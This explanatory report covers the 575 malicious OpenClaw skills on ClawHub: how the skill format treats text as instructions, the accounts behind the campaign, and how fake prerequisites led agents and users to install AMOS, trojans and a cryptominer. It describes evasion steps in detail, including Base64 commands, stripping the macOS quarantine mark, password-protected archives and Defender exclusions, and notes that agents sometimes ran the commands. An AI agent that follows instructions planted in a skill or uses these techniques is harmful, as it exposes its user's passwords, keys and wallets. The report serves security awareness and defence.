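# The 575 malicious OpenClaw skills: what was found, how they worked and what followed

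## What are OpenClaw skills, and why can one install malware?

In November 2026 the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious skills, or add-ons, for the AI agent OpenClaw, based on a count from spring 2026. The skills posed as utilities and delivered trojans, cryptominers and infostealers, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

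An AI agent is a program that lets a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, take actions on a computer as well as write answers. The malware is of familiar types. A trojan is a harmful program disguised as a useful one. A cryptominer uses the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. An infostealer sends the attacker copies of passwords, keys, wallet files and similar data. Infected machines usually fetch malware or receive commands from the attacker's computer, called a command server. Skills gave criminals a new way to get malware onto machines because of how much of a machine OpenClaw can reach and how it treats the text of a skill.

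### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that runs on the user's computer or a rented server and takes requests through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced its names through dated revisions of the project's introductory file: Warelay on 24 November 2025, CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. When announcing the last change, Steinberger wrote that the legal team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked him to reconsider "Clawd", and that Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

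The project's rapid name changes helped impostors. TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw* describes how hackers published a fake Moltbot add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The add-on worked as promised but also carried a trojan.

OpenClaw works with models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and connects the chosen one to the user's machine. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, perhaps through WhatsApp, for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list. The gateway, which holds the connections to the messaging apps, receives the message and routes it to the right session. The runtime, which manages the model, then assembles a prompt from the message and any relevant stored context. The model can answer in text or call a tool to read a file, open a web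 page, send a message or run a command. OpenClaw carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which may call another tool before it answers.

One of those tools is the command line, a text interface for starting programs and changing files. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the agent's links to the operating system, along with local files and the web browser. A chat message can therefore lead the agent to run a command on the computer. This ability makes OpenClaw useful, but it also gives anyone who can influence what the model reads some chance of influencing what the computer does.

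Steinberger no longer runs the project alone. In February 2026 he joined OpenAI, and Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026) that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, now maintains the software with a small paid staff and many volunteers. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation, which lists the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI among the others. The Chinese company Tencent has supplied full-time maintainers for security and for ClawHub, the registry of skills. Red Hat, a founding member, says it joined partly because a single corporate backer might otherwise make the licence more restrictive.

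The project is very large for open-source software. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that it had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 81,000 forks (copies that others can modify) on 26 August 2026. By OpenClaw's own count, 933 people contributed to version 2.0, which came out four days later. The foundation also cites 4.5 million new OpenClaw agents a week but does not explain how it counts them, and the number of people using the software could be much smaller.

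### A harmless skill, step by step

Anthropic, not OpenClaw, introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper includes a harmless example called pdf-processing, which extracts text and tables from PDF files.

The PDF skill is a folder containing a small program, extract.py, and a text file, SKILL.md. The text file has a short header with the skill's name and a description of what it does and when to use it, in this case whenever the user mentions PDFs. The body contains instructions, in ordinary English, for the agent to run extract.py on the user's file. A skill needs only a name, a description and some written instructions, not a program, so a person who cannot code can write one.

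Suppose the author publishes pdf-processing on ClawHub. The registry stores it as a numbered version and shows its files, download count and user stars. A user installs it with one command, and OpenClaw copies the folder into the agent's workspace (its working directory on the user's machine). With ClawHub enabled, an agent can also search for skills automatically, according to the United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*. OpenClaw's documentation page *Skills* lists workspace skills as the highest priority, so if an installed skill has the same name as one that came with OpenClaw, OpenClaw uses the installed one.

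At the start of each session, OpenClaw checks which skills the agent can use. A skill may be unusable because, for example, it requires a different operating system or a program that the user has not installed. OpenClaw then lists the usable skills in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation. Each entry contains only the skill's name, description and folder location, and takes up about 24 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) plus the length of those fields. OpenClaw leaves out the body of SKILL.md at this stage, which keeps the prompt short even when the user has many skills.

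When the user asks for the tables in an invoice, the model matches the request to the description of pdf-processing, and the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md. The skill author's instructions then enter the model's context, the text it uses to work out its next step. Li and colleagues stress that the framework treats these instructions as directives from whoever operates the agent, although a stranger may have written them.

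The model follows the instructions and calls for extract.py to run. OpenClaw runs it with the agent's existing permissions, which are broad by default. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, commands run directly on the user's machine without the user's approval, and sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, is off. The developers designed OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, and OpenClaw's guidance on security audits describes full command execution as "the chosen default" for such setups. So extract.py can read the invoice, and nothing in the default setup stops it from also reading the user's other documents, browser data or cryptocurrency wallet.

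Users can limit what a skill can do. With sandboxing on, OpenClaw's standard profile prevents commands from using the network or altering the system. An owner can also restrict an agent to a list of approved skills, but the list controls only which skills the model sees, and an agent that can run commands can still run any command. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API, a service for developers, but can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. How much damage a skill can do therefore depends heavily on the product and its settings. The format has no binding statement of what a skill needs, so a user who sets up a sandbox cannot easily tell whether it is tight enough.

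### How the same format carries malware

A dishonest author could leave the description of pdf-processing unchanged and replace extract.py with a program that also copies wallet files. That would be an ordinary trojan, and the agent would run it as part of the task.

The author could also leave the program alone and add a sentence to the text, claiming that the skill needs a helper application that must first be installed from a certain place. If the claim is false and the application is malware, the sentence is a fake prerequisite. It does not look odd, because legitimate skills have real prerequisites. The header of SKILL.md can list programs the skill depends on, and OpenClaw's Mac interface can fetch them from software registries or a web address. Users who have set up a few skills will have learned that installing something extra is normal.

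Text alone can harm the agent's owner, because the agent can already read files and send messages. This kind of attack is close to prompt injection, in which an AI system obeys instructions in text it should treat only as data. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise a web page and finds hidden text there telling it to disclose private information. In principle, a developer could teach the model to treat web pages only as data, but nobody has made that defence reliable. When Steinberger announced the OpenClaw name in January 2026, he called prompt injection "still an industry-wide unsolved problem". Malicious skills are even harder to defend against, because the agent is supposed to obey skills. SKILL.md consists entirely of instructions, and the harmful ones have the same form as the honest ones.

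A skill also stays trusted after the user approves it. Li and colleagues report a demonstration from December 2025 in which security researchers used a doctored skill to run live ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. This was a laboratory attack on the skill format, weeks before the first large campaign on ClawHub. In the documentation, OpenClaw's developers tell users to treat other people's skills as "untrusted code" and to read them before enabling them.

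### Who could publish on ClawHub

In early 2026, almost anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub. The security news site The Hacker News reported in February that ClawHub only required publishers to have an account at least one week old on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. ClawHub's documentation still included the rule in May, with the explanation that the wait "slows down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors".

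A waiting period stops someone from opening an account and flooding the registry the same day, but it does little against an attacker who plans a week ahead or takes over an older account. Nobody had to review a skill's contents before it was published. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, the researcher Paul McCarty attributed the attacks he had found to this lack of review and to users being deceived, and said they required "no technical exploits".

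A skill's popularity was not a reliable sign that it was safe. The magazine also describes an experiment by Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester who later became the project's security representative. O'Reilly published a skill with a backdoor (a hidden means of entry) and artificially inflated its popularity, and many users then installed it. This was a proof of concept, but a criminal could have done the same.

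ClawHub has since grown a good deal. In May 2026, a listing on Product Hunt, a site where developers present new software, credited it with more than 52,700 tools and 12 million downloads, counting plugins as well as skills. ClawHub has also changed its procedures. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* describes automated checks on what people publish, and under OpenClaw's publishing guide, new releases may stay out of normal circulation until a review ends.

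### Skills compared with software packages

Malicious skills resemble malicious packages on npm and PyPI, the public registries from which JavaScript and Python developers install code that other people wrote. Anyone with an account can publish there, generally without human review, and attackers have long used both registries. Installing a malicious package or skill exposes the user to a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or components they choose to install. The harmful code ordinarily runs with the privileges of the person who starts it.

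A skill differs from an npm package in how its text is used. An agent reads a skill's SKILL.md file in order to act on it, so a harmful sentence there can have the same effect as a harmful program. An npm package usually comes with a written description too, but installing the package doesn't make the computer act on that description. A lie in it does harm only if a person believes it or an AI agent happens to read it. Anyone who checks a skill therefore has to understand any code it contains, as they would for a package, and also judge what an agent would do after reading the text.

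The agent's access to its user's mail, messages and other accounts adds to the danger. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that a compromised extension to such an assistant becomes "delegated execution plus delegated authority". A malicious package on a developer's machine can also do great damage, so the difference is one of degree, but OpenClaw users give their agent this access on purpose. The foundation says many of them had never written a line of code before, and those users would find it hard to follow the advice to read a skill before enabling it.

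ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of AI add-on that OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, avoided several of these problems. They ran on their provider's servers and put no code on the user's machine. Each had to declare a fixed set of operations, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before publication. Li and colleagues attribute the plugins' failure partly to these restrictions, because writing a plugin took programming skill and a fixed list of operations could not express a long procedure. Skills removed both obstacles by letting authors write instructions in plain language and bundle any program.

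## What did the November 2026 report say, and when were the 575 skills found?

Acronis first published the figure on 30 April 2026, more than six months before the November headline. About 93% of the skills came from two accounts. Other researchers had named one account in early February and almost certainly found the other that month.

### A short passage in a broad report

Acronis is a Swiss company that sells security and data protection software, much of it to managed service providers, which run IT for other businesses. On 9 November 2026 it released *Acronis TRU Cyber Pulse 2026*, the first edition of a survey by its Threat Research Unit (TRU) of the year's threats.

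In the press release, Acronis (2026) listed seven key findings. They concern lone attackers who use AI to run large operations, infostealers, attacks on security software, the shrinking time between when a flaw is disclosed and when attackers use it, the abuse of trusted online services, ransomware on business servers, and break-ins that spread from a service provider to its clients. None of the seven mentions OpenClaw or skills. The closest is the one on trusted services, for which Acronis's examples are GitHub and the messaging app Telegram.

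Help Net Security put the skills in its headline the next day, but staff writer Anamarija Pogorelec gave them only three sentences in the article. Two summarise the finding, and the third explains in general terms what a skill can do. Pogorelec gave no date for the count, no account names and no number of infected computers. The figure of 575 is the number of skills, not of successful attacks.

The rest of the article covers other investigations. It opens with BOSSAI, a case in which one operator connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools and assigned them tasks through the chat apps WeChat and LINE. The targets included emergency services in Taiwan and universities in Thailand. *AI agenti pomáhají hackerům řídit rozsáhlé útoky*, an article on the Czech trade site Channeltrends, also names BOSSAI among the most interesting cases in the report.

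### The same figure in April

The figure of 575 comes from an Acronis post called "Poisoning the well: AI supply chain attacks on Hugging Face and OpenClaw". In its index of articles, Acronis dates the post 30 April 2026 and summarises it as being about attackers who exploit trust in AI platforms to deliver malware. The post covers malware on both ClawHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets.

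A day later, SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* reported "close to 600" malicious skills on ClawHub from 13 developer accounts. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* gave the exact figure, 575. Both listed the same three types of malware and two operating systems as Help Net Security in November.

A new count by Acronis over the summer is very unlikely to have produced 575 again, because counts of malicious skills changed quickly in 2026. The security company Koi, which named the main campaign on ClawHub ClawHavoc, first found 341 malicious skills. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) raised the total to 824 in an update dated 16 February, by which time ClawHub had grown from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700. The registry kept growing after that.

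Acronis also presents the Cyber Pulse report as a collection of its work over the year. According to the press release, the report "synthesizes findings from investigations" into incidents, malware campaigns and attackers. Acronis's research page has recent posts on several of the cases that Help Net Security mentions: the ransomware group The Gentlemen (21 October), the Qilin ransomware (28 October) and BOSSAI (4 November). It lists no new post on OpenClaw skills alongside them. The November figure therefore restates the April count and gives no reason to think there was a new wave of attacks in the autumn.

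A report on the whole year can properly include a finding from the spring. The confusion comes from the headline, which was in the past tense, gave no date, and appeared when most readers had no reason to remember a blog post from April.

### Two accounts and 533 skills

The breakdown by account, as SecurityWeek and Cyber Security News reported it, is very uneven:

| ClawHub account | Malicious skills | Share of 575 |
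|---|---|---|
| hightower6eu | 334 | 58% |
| sakaen736jih | 199 | 35% |
| 11 other accounts together | 42 | 7% |

The two large accounts together published 533 of the skills. The other 11 accounts averaged fewer than four each. If the true total is slightly above 575, as "more than 575" implies, the extra skills also belong to these smaller accounts.

The 13 accounts could belong to 13 attackers or to far fewer, because one person or group can hold several. Cyber Security News calls hightower6eu and sakaen736jih two "threat actors", meaning two separate attackers, but the breakdown doesn't establish that.

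The attacks were also less varied than the number of skills suggests. *KI-Assistent OpenClaw wird zur Malware-Falle*, in the German magazine IT-Administrator, describes how the attackers made dozens of near-copies of a skill under slightly different names, for popular themes such as automatic updates, ClawHub itself and the betting site Polymarket. OpenSourceMalware, a team that tracks malicious open-source software, included "clawwhub" and "cllawhub" in an early list in *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto*. Those names would catch people who mistyped the registry's name. Of 353 skills from what the team called the second wave, 341 told users to download the same file, and the other 12 all pointed to a second file.

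Near-copies help an attacker even when they all deliver the same malware, because they fill the search results and the others remain if the registry removes one. But 334 skills from one account are closer to a single attack spread through 334 listings than to 334 separate attacks.

### Most of the skills date from winter

OpenSourceMalware had named the account hightower6eu by early February 2026. Its researchers found 386 malicious skills that attackers published on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 2 February, and IT-Administrator reports that 354 of them came from this account, about 50 a day for a week. ClawHub's rule that a publisher's GitHub account must be at least a week old evidently did not limit how much the publisher could upload afterwards.

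Acronis counted 334 skills from hightower6eu, 20 fewer than OpenSourceMalware counted in February. The difference may be because OpenSourceMalware included skills on GitHub, or because Acronis used a stricter test or missed skills that had disappeared. The account's total had not grown by the time Acronis published, and a second burst of uploads in March or April would normally have raised it.

Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* covers a February analysis in which the security company Bitdefender linked a single user to 199 fake skills. Acronis later counted exactly 199 for sakaen736jih. This was almost certainly the same account, because it is very unlikely that two accounts on the same registry would each have 199 malicious skills within three months.

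The attackers' command server also matches. Cyber Security News reports that the macOS skills Acronis found fetch AMOS (Atomic Stealer), an infostealer that its makers rent out to other criminals, from a command server. IT-Administrator gives the same IP address for the command server behind the skills of late January and early February. The April post therefore described at least some of the infrastructure that other researchers had already exposed.

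Neither outlet names the 11 smaller accounts that uploaded the other 42 skills or dates their uploads, so some of these skills may have appeared later, in March or April. Even if all of them did, they would make up only 7% of the total.

Several organisations were raising the alarm in the same few days of February. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), from a service that checks files against many antivirus programs, reported hundreds of actively malicious skills on 2 February. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, followed two days later. Acronis itself wrote about OpenClaw on 23 February, in an overview of the software's design, adoption and risks. The main dates are these:

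| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January to 2 February | Attackers publish 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from hightower6eu |
| 2 February | VirusTotal reports hundreds of malicious skills |
| 4 February | ThaiCERT issues its warning |
| February | Bitdefender links one user to 199 fake skills |
| 16 February | Koi raises its count from 341 to 824 |
| 23 February | Acronis publishes its overview of OpenClaw |
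| 30 April | Acronis publishes "Poisoning the well", the origin of the 575 figure |
| 1 May | SecurityWeek reports "close to 600" skills from 13 accounts |
| 9 November | Acronis releases the Cyber Pulse report |
| 10 November | Help Net Security puts "over 575" in a headline |

### How Acronis counted, and whether the skills were still online

Acronis's short summary of the April post does not explain how its researchers found the skills, when they collected them or what criteria they used to classify a skill as malicious. SecurityWeek, Cyber Security News and the November press release don't report these details either. The coverage also does not report whether anyone could still install the skills on 30 April.

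SecurityWeek quotes Acronis as cautioning that the full extent of the activity is hard to measure and "likely higher" than what Acronis found. In context, this refers to Hugging Face and is not an estimate that ClawHub held more than 575 malicious skills.

The missing collection date matters because a researcher can count a skill long after it has left the registry. In February, Trend Micro, another security company, examined 39 malicious skills that ClawHub had already taken down and found their code still in ClawHub's GitHub repository. Copies were also available on other skill sites. Acronis could have scanned the live registry in April, worked from archived copies like these, or collected its sample in February and published later. If it scanned the live registry, hundreds of skills from two exposed accounts had stayed up for over two months, which would be a serious failure by ClawHub.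 Archived copies or a February sample would show only that the skills had once been in the registry.

Removal was slow at first. When OpenSourceMalware published its findings, most of the 386 skills were still available, although its researchers had contacted Steinberger and the ClawHub team several times.

Most of the 575 skills could probably no longer be downloaded when Acronis published the number in April, and this is even more likely for November. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed ClawHub from February to May. During that period the registry introduced screening that blocks the download of skills it flags as malicious. The team found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked, and OpenClaw banned the accounts the team reported. Unit 42 was looking for persistent and evasive cases, so the five are not a full count. Still, if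 hundreds of skills from hightower6eu and sakaen736jih had remained available, the team would very likely have come across them.

Criminals kept making malicious skills after the winter. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that the security company ESET's count of malicious skills for all kinds of AI agents rose from about 600 in March to over 3,000 in May. By the end of that period ESET was also scanning about 15 times as many skills, so much of the increase may come from the wider search. ESET's and Unit 42's figures both end in May. Finding the number of malicious skills on ClawHub in November 2026 would require a separate count, and the 575 figure cannot be used in its place.

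## How did a skill put malware on a Mac or a Windows PC?

Most malicious skills on ClawHub listed a fake prerequisite that led to malware, rather than containing the malware themselves. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills from the registry, or 86%. Its sample leans towards known campaigns, because the researchers started from skills that others had reported, then searched for more by the same accounts. Koi, which checked every skill on ClawHub in early February, found a higher share, at least 335 of 341 malicious skills.

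One of these skills, "Yahoo Finance", came from hightower6eu, the account behind more than half of Acronis's 575 malicious skills. VirusTotal examined the skill and the Mac and Windows programs it led to. Koi lists files with the same digital fingerprints, so the two companies' findings can be combined to trace one infection from the search result to the stolen data.

### The search result

An OpenClaw user who searched ClawHub for a Yahoo Finance skill in early February would probably have found several malicious ones. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counts at least 26 copies from the account hightower6eu, and in Koi's list most of the names differ only in five random characters at the end. The same account published at least 43 Polymarket skills and 60 YouTube skills. Li and colleagues write that the attackers also inflated download counts and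 ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones.

Koi sorted its first 341 malicious skills by theme:

| Theme | Skills | What the listing offered |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency tools | 111 | Wallet utilities, wallet tracking, trading signals |
| YouTube utilities | 57 | Summaries, thumbnails, video downloads |
| Finance and social media | 51 | Yahoo Finance data, trends on X |
| Polymarket bots | 34 | Automated betting |
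| Imitations of ClawHub | 29 | The registry's own command-line tool |
| Updaters | 28 | Automatic software updates |
| Google Workspace | 17 | Access to Gmail, Calendar, Sheets and Drive |
| Ethereum fee trackers | 15 | Current transaction costs |
| "Lost Bitcoin" finders | 3 | Dormant Bitcoin addresses |

The counts for each theme add up to 345, so Koi must have counted a few skills twice. By 16 February, Koi had found about 25 more themes, including coding agents, PDF tools and fake security scanners.

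Nearly all the skills in the second wave led to the same download, whatever they claimed to do, so a skill's theme affected who installed the malware much more than what the malware stole. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, matches each theme to an audience and a motive. It suggests, for example, that the Google Workspace skills were for stealing company documents and the YouTube skills for hijacking social media accounts. The audiences are plausible, but the shared download makes the separate motives doubtful.

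OpenSourceMalware found that the first malicious skills, from late January, each had 500 to 700 lines of documentation describing believable cryptocurrency trading features. Antiy CERT suspects that the attackers had an AI model write it. Long documentation makes a skill look like serious work and gives readers more text to skim past.

Later skills could be much shorter. Antiy CERT analyzed a Google-themed one whose SKILL.md was only about 5.5 kilobytes, roughly two pages of text. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reproduces the text of another Yahoo Finance skill, from the account jordanprater. That skill had no finance functions, and its text was little more than the installation notice. Attackers could produce copies like these in bulk, and *Technical Report* (2026), a survey of threats to agent skills, identifies one publisher who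 used a program to generate more than 40.

### The fake prerequisite

The malicious part of a typical listing was a section headed "Prerequisites". Several of the January skills listed "AuthTool" as the required program, which supposedly handled authentication. OpenSourceMalware describes a large warning box, drawn with text characters, that announced a critical requirement and asked readers to choose their operating system. The attackers repeated this requirement in the setup instructions, the troubleshooting advice and the summary.

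In later skills, the attackers named the invented program after OpenClaw, calling it "openclaw-agent", "openclawcli" or "openclaw-core". These are believable names for missing components, particularly to someone who installed OpenClaw a few days earlier and doesn't know what it includes.

OpenSourceMalware compares the trick to ClickFix, a type of fraud in which a web page shows victims an invented problem and a command that will supposedly fix it, so they willingly run the attacker's command. Antiy CERT says ClickFix spread quickly from 2024, and argues that it works well on technically skilled people because programmers install extra components all the time and have stopped worrying about it, while a beginner may not manage to open a command line. It gives no figures for this, but many early OpenClaw users were programmers.

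Ordinary antivirus software has little to detect in such a skill. None of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the Yahoo Finance package, because it contained almost no code. VirusTotal then ran Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to read the whole skill and summarise what would happen if someone followed it. Code Insight flagged the instruction to download and run an outside program. By 2 February, VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from hightower6eu in the same way. It classed all of them as malicious, and all had a similar setup step.

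An AI model that reads the text can still miss the attack. Trend Micro found a skill that told users to install "OpenClawCLI" from a website, and VirusTotal had labelled it benign. The only suspicious thing in the file was the link to the page that contained the malicious command.

### From the command to the stolen files on a Mac

The Yahoo Finance skill sent Mac users to a page on a public site for sharing text and code. The page contained a script to paste into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program. The user, or in some cases the agent, then ran it.

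Putting the command on a separate page kept it out of the skill, where a scan of ClawHub might have caught it. Unit 42 notes that the attackers could also switch to different malware by editing the page, without changing the published skill. Some of the January skills skipped the page and put the command directly in SKILL.md.

Koi found that the first half of the command only displayed a line of text with the web address of a supposed setup wizard. In the AuthTool skills, the line showed an address on Apple's download servers instead. The Mac never contacted either address, and the text was there to make the command look official.

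The second half contained a long string of letters and digits in Base64, a standard way to write data as plain text. A person looking at the string can't read it, but anyone can decode it in a moment because Base64 is not encryption. The command decoded the string into a short instruction and ran it. The instruction made the Mac download and run a script from the command server.

The new script downloaded a program from the same server into the Mac's temporary folder. It then removed the program's quarantine mark, gave it permission to run and started it. macOS normally attaches this mark to files from the internet. When someone first opens a marked program, Apple's Gatekeeper checks whether it comes from a registered developer. OpenSourceMalware notes that removing the mark bypasses Gatekeeper.

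The attackers had good reason to avoid that check. Koi found that the program had a makeshift signature, the kind developers use for testing, instead of an Apple developer certificate. Trend Micro reports that Apple's security assessment rejected a sample with the same type of signature.

The program was about 521 kilobytes and ran on Macs with either Intel or Apple processors. Koi could read only 17 pieces of text in it because the attackers had encrypted the rest, which the program decrypted while running. Once started, the program showed a fake box asking for the user's Mac password. Antiy CERT found the box's wording in the decrypted settings of its samples.

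In Trend Micro's test, the malware then requested control of Finder, the Mac's file manager. OpenClaw users may already have given that permission so that their agent could handle files. An attentive victim could still have stopped at the strange command, the password box or the Finder request. But someone who believes they are installing a necessary component expects to be asked for a password.

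With the password and file access, the program collected the targeted data, compressed it into a ZIP file and uploaded it to a server. Trend Micro found nothing in this variant that would restart it after a reboot. An infostealer doesn't need to restart, because it can steal the data in one run.

Unit 42 reports that some of the fake updater skills also created a scheduled job that maintained the connection to the command server even after the user removed the skill. According to Trend Micro, the malware could also install tampered versions of Ledger Live and Trezor Suite, two programs for managing cryptocurrency. Trend Micro did not see this happen in its own test, but it did download the tampered Ledger Live.

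### AMOS or NovaStealer?

The Mac malware was probably AMOS, which is how VirusTotal, Koi, Trend Micro and Antiy CERT all identified their samples from the campaign. The first identification, which was probably wrong, came from OpenSourceMalware. It analysed the program behind a January skill called axiom-agent and concluded, after consulting other researchers, that this was "probably a new strain of the NovaStealer malware".

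OpenSourceMalware's sample was a different file from any of theirs, so in principle both names could be right. But it came from the same command server, and at 521,440 bytes it is exactly the size of the AMOS sample that Antiy CERT describes. Two unrelated programs would be unlikely to match to the byte, so the attackers most likely made both with the same AMOS kit and slightly different settings.

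A shared tag links the other samples more directly. Koi found the tag, ten random letters, in the program's signature. It also appears in the settings that Antiy CERT decrypted and in the upload that Trend Micro recorded, so the three companies were almost certainly looking at the work of one operation. The upload also carried a user number, 47. Trend Micro does not explain the number, but a service that rents malware to many criminals would need something like it to keep the data each one stole separate.

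The infostealer AMOS costs $500 to $1,000 a month on Telegram, according to Koi, so the people behind the skills didn't have to write their own. They only needed a way to get victims to run it. Trend Micro says AMOS customers had already tried pirated Mac software, ClickFix pages and manipulated answers from ChatGPT and Grok.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) links the attacks on Macs to reports that people were buying Mac Minis to run OpenClaw around the clock. That would make Macs attractive targets, but the same skills usually had instructions for Windows too.

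In May 2026 Unit 42 found two skills for users of the charting service TradingView that used the same type of prerequisite, text-sharing page and Base64 command as the earlier skills. They led to a new command server and a different Mac infostealer, called cluw. The old AMOS server was still running more than three months after researchers first exposed it.

### From the archive to the trojan on a Windows PC

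VirusTotal found that the Yahoo Finance skill contained instructions for Windows users to download a ZIP archive from GitHub, open it with the password "openclaw" and run the program inside, openclaw-agent.exe. Antiy CERT thinks the attackers chose GitHub because users trust it.

The attackers put a password on the ZIP archive to stop scanners from checking the files in it. An antivirus program can normally unpack an archive, but without the password it finds only encrypted data. The attackers printed the password next to the link so that the victim could open the archive. Antiy CERT says the password defeats both GitHub's automatic scans and the antivirus software on the user's PC.

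The protection ends when the victim opens the archive. VirusTotal scanned the unpacked program, and several antivirus products recognised it as a trojan. Up-to-date antivirus software could therefore have stopped the infection at the last step, unless the victim switched it off or ignored the warning.

The other Yahoo Finance skill, from jordanprater, used a different archive. Suwansathit and colleagues found seven blocks of data in it with an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of 7.94 to 7.96 bits per byte, close to the maximum of 8. They consider these values consistent with encryption, though well-compressed data can have nearly as high an entropy. The attackers kept the loader, the program that starts the malware, at a separate GitHub address, so someone who looked through the first project would have found nothing that could run by itself.

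Koi describes openclaw-agent.exe as a trojan that can record keystrokes, so it could capture passwords as the victim typed them, along with API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service) and other sensitive data on the machine. Its makers packed it with VMProtect, a tool that makes a program's code hard to analyse. Cyber Security News reports that Acronis also found VMProtect-packed trojans behind the 575 skills, so some of those trojans may have been openclaw-agent.exe.

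### The cryptominer

Acronis found a second Windows payload that did more to hide and to stay on the machine. According to Cyber Security News, which gives the most detailed account, the malware kept its text encrypted until it ran, and only then looked up the Windows functions it needed. Examining the file without running it therefore reveals little about what it does.

Next, the malware injected code into explorer.exe, the Windows process that displays the desktop and taskbar. Injection places code in the memory of a running program, so the code runs as part of that program. A user who checks the list of active programs sees explorer.exe, which is there on any normal PC.

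The code injected into explorer.exe contacted a command server over an encrypted web connection and downloaded a cryptominer. The attackers had named the miner svchost.exe, after a genuine Windows process. Windows normally runs many copies of that process at once, so few users would notice another.

To keep the miner running, the malware then created Windows scheduled tasks, which start programs at set times or after certain events. It also added exclusions to Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, so that Defender would not check certain locations. Persistence matters less for an infostealer, because stolen passwords keep their value after the malware has gone, than for a cryptominer, which earns money only while it is running.

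VPN Central's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* describes the same steps. Neither outlet reports how many of the 575 skills led to the miner. VirusTotal and Koi do not mention the miner in their February posts, so the attackers may have introduced it later or used it with only some of the skills.

### What the malware took

The best evidence is for the Mac. Trend Micro analysed two AMOS samples and recorded what the malware collected. OpenSourceMalware examined the contents of its own sample and drew up a list of likely targets. The two lists agree on passwords and cryptocurrency but not on the files that matter most to programmers:

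| Data | Trend Micro's findings | OpenSourceMalware's likely targets |
|---|---|---|
| Apple keychain (the Mac's password store) | Taken | Listed |
| Browser data | Passwords, cookies and saved cards from 19 browsers | Saved passwords from Chrome, Firefox and Safari |
| Cryptocurrency | Data from 150 wallets and 17 desktop wallet programs | Wallet files, browser wallets, recovery phrases, exchange keys |
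| Documents | Common file types in Desktop, Documents and Downloads | Recovery phrases saved in files |
| Notes and messages | Apple Notes, Telegram, Discord | Not listed |
| SSH keys (for logging in to servers) and cloud credentials | Not listed | Listed |
| .env files | Ignored | Listed |

The documents included text files, spreadsheets, PDFs and KeePass password databases. The variant Trend Micro described also took the Mac's username and password and a description of its hardware and software.

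Programmers store the keys and passwords that their software needs in a text file called a .env file. OpenClaw kept its keys to AI services in one. The malware did not take these keys, which is odd because an attacker could use them to run up charges on the victim's account. Trend Micro says it does not know the reason.

Trend Micro's finding is more reliable for the samples it tested, because it watched the malware collect and send files, while OpenSourceMalware was making an informed guess. But Trend Micro's result may not hold for every copy. Antiy CERT compared the settings of several AMOS samples and found that they differed mainly in which types of file to steal, so one sample could skip .env files and another could take them.

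The omission suggests that the attackers hadn't adapted this variant to OpenClaw. They used the agent's popularity to spread a general-purpose infostealer, which didn't collect the one file with the agent's own keys. Victims could still lose other valuable keys. AMOS can steal SSH keys and the history of commands typed in Terminal, according to Antiy CERT and Koi, and many people keep passwords or API keys in ordinary notes.

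### Skills with the malicious code inside

A few skills contained the malicious code themselves. Koi found two, better-polymarket and polymarket-all-in-one, that appeared to have a working search function for Polymarket. One line, around line 180 in the middle of hundreds of lines of normal code, contacted an attacker's server whenever the user searched for a market.

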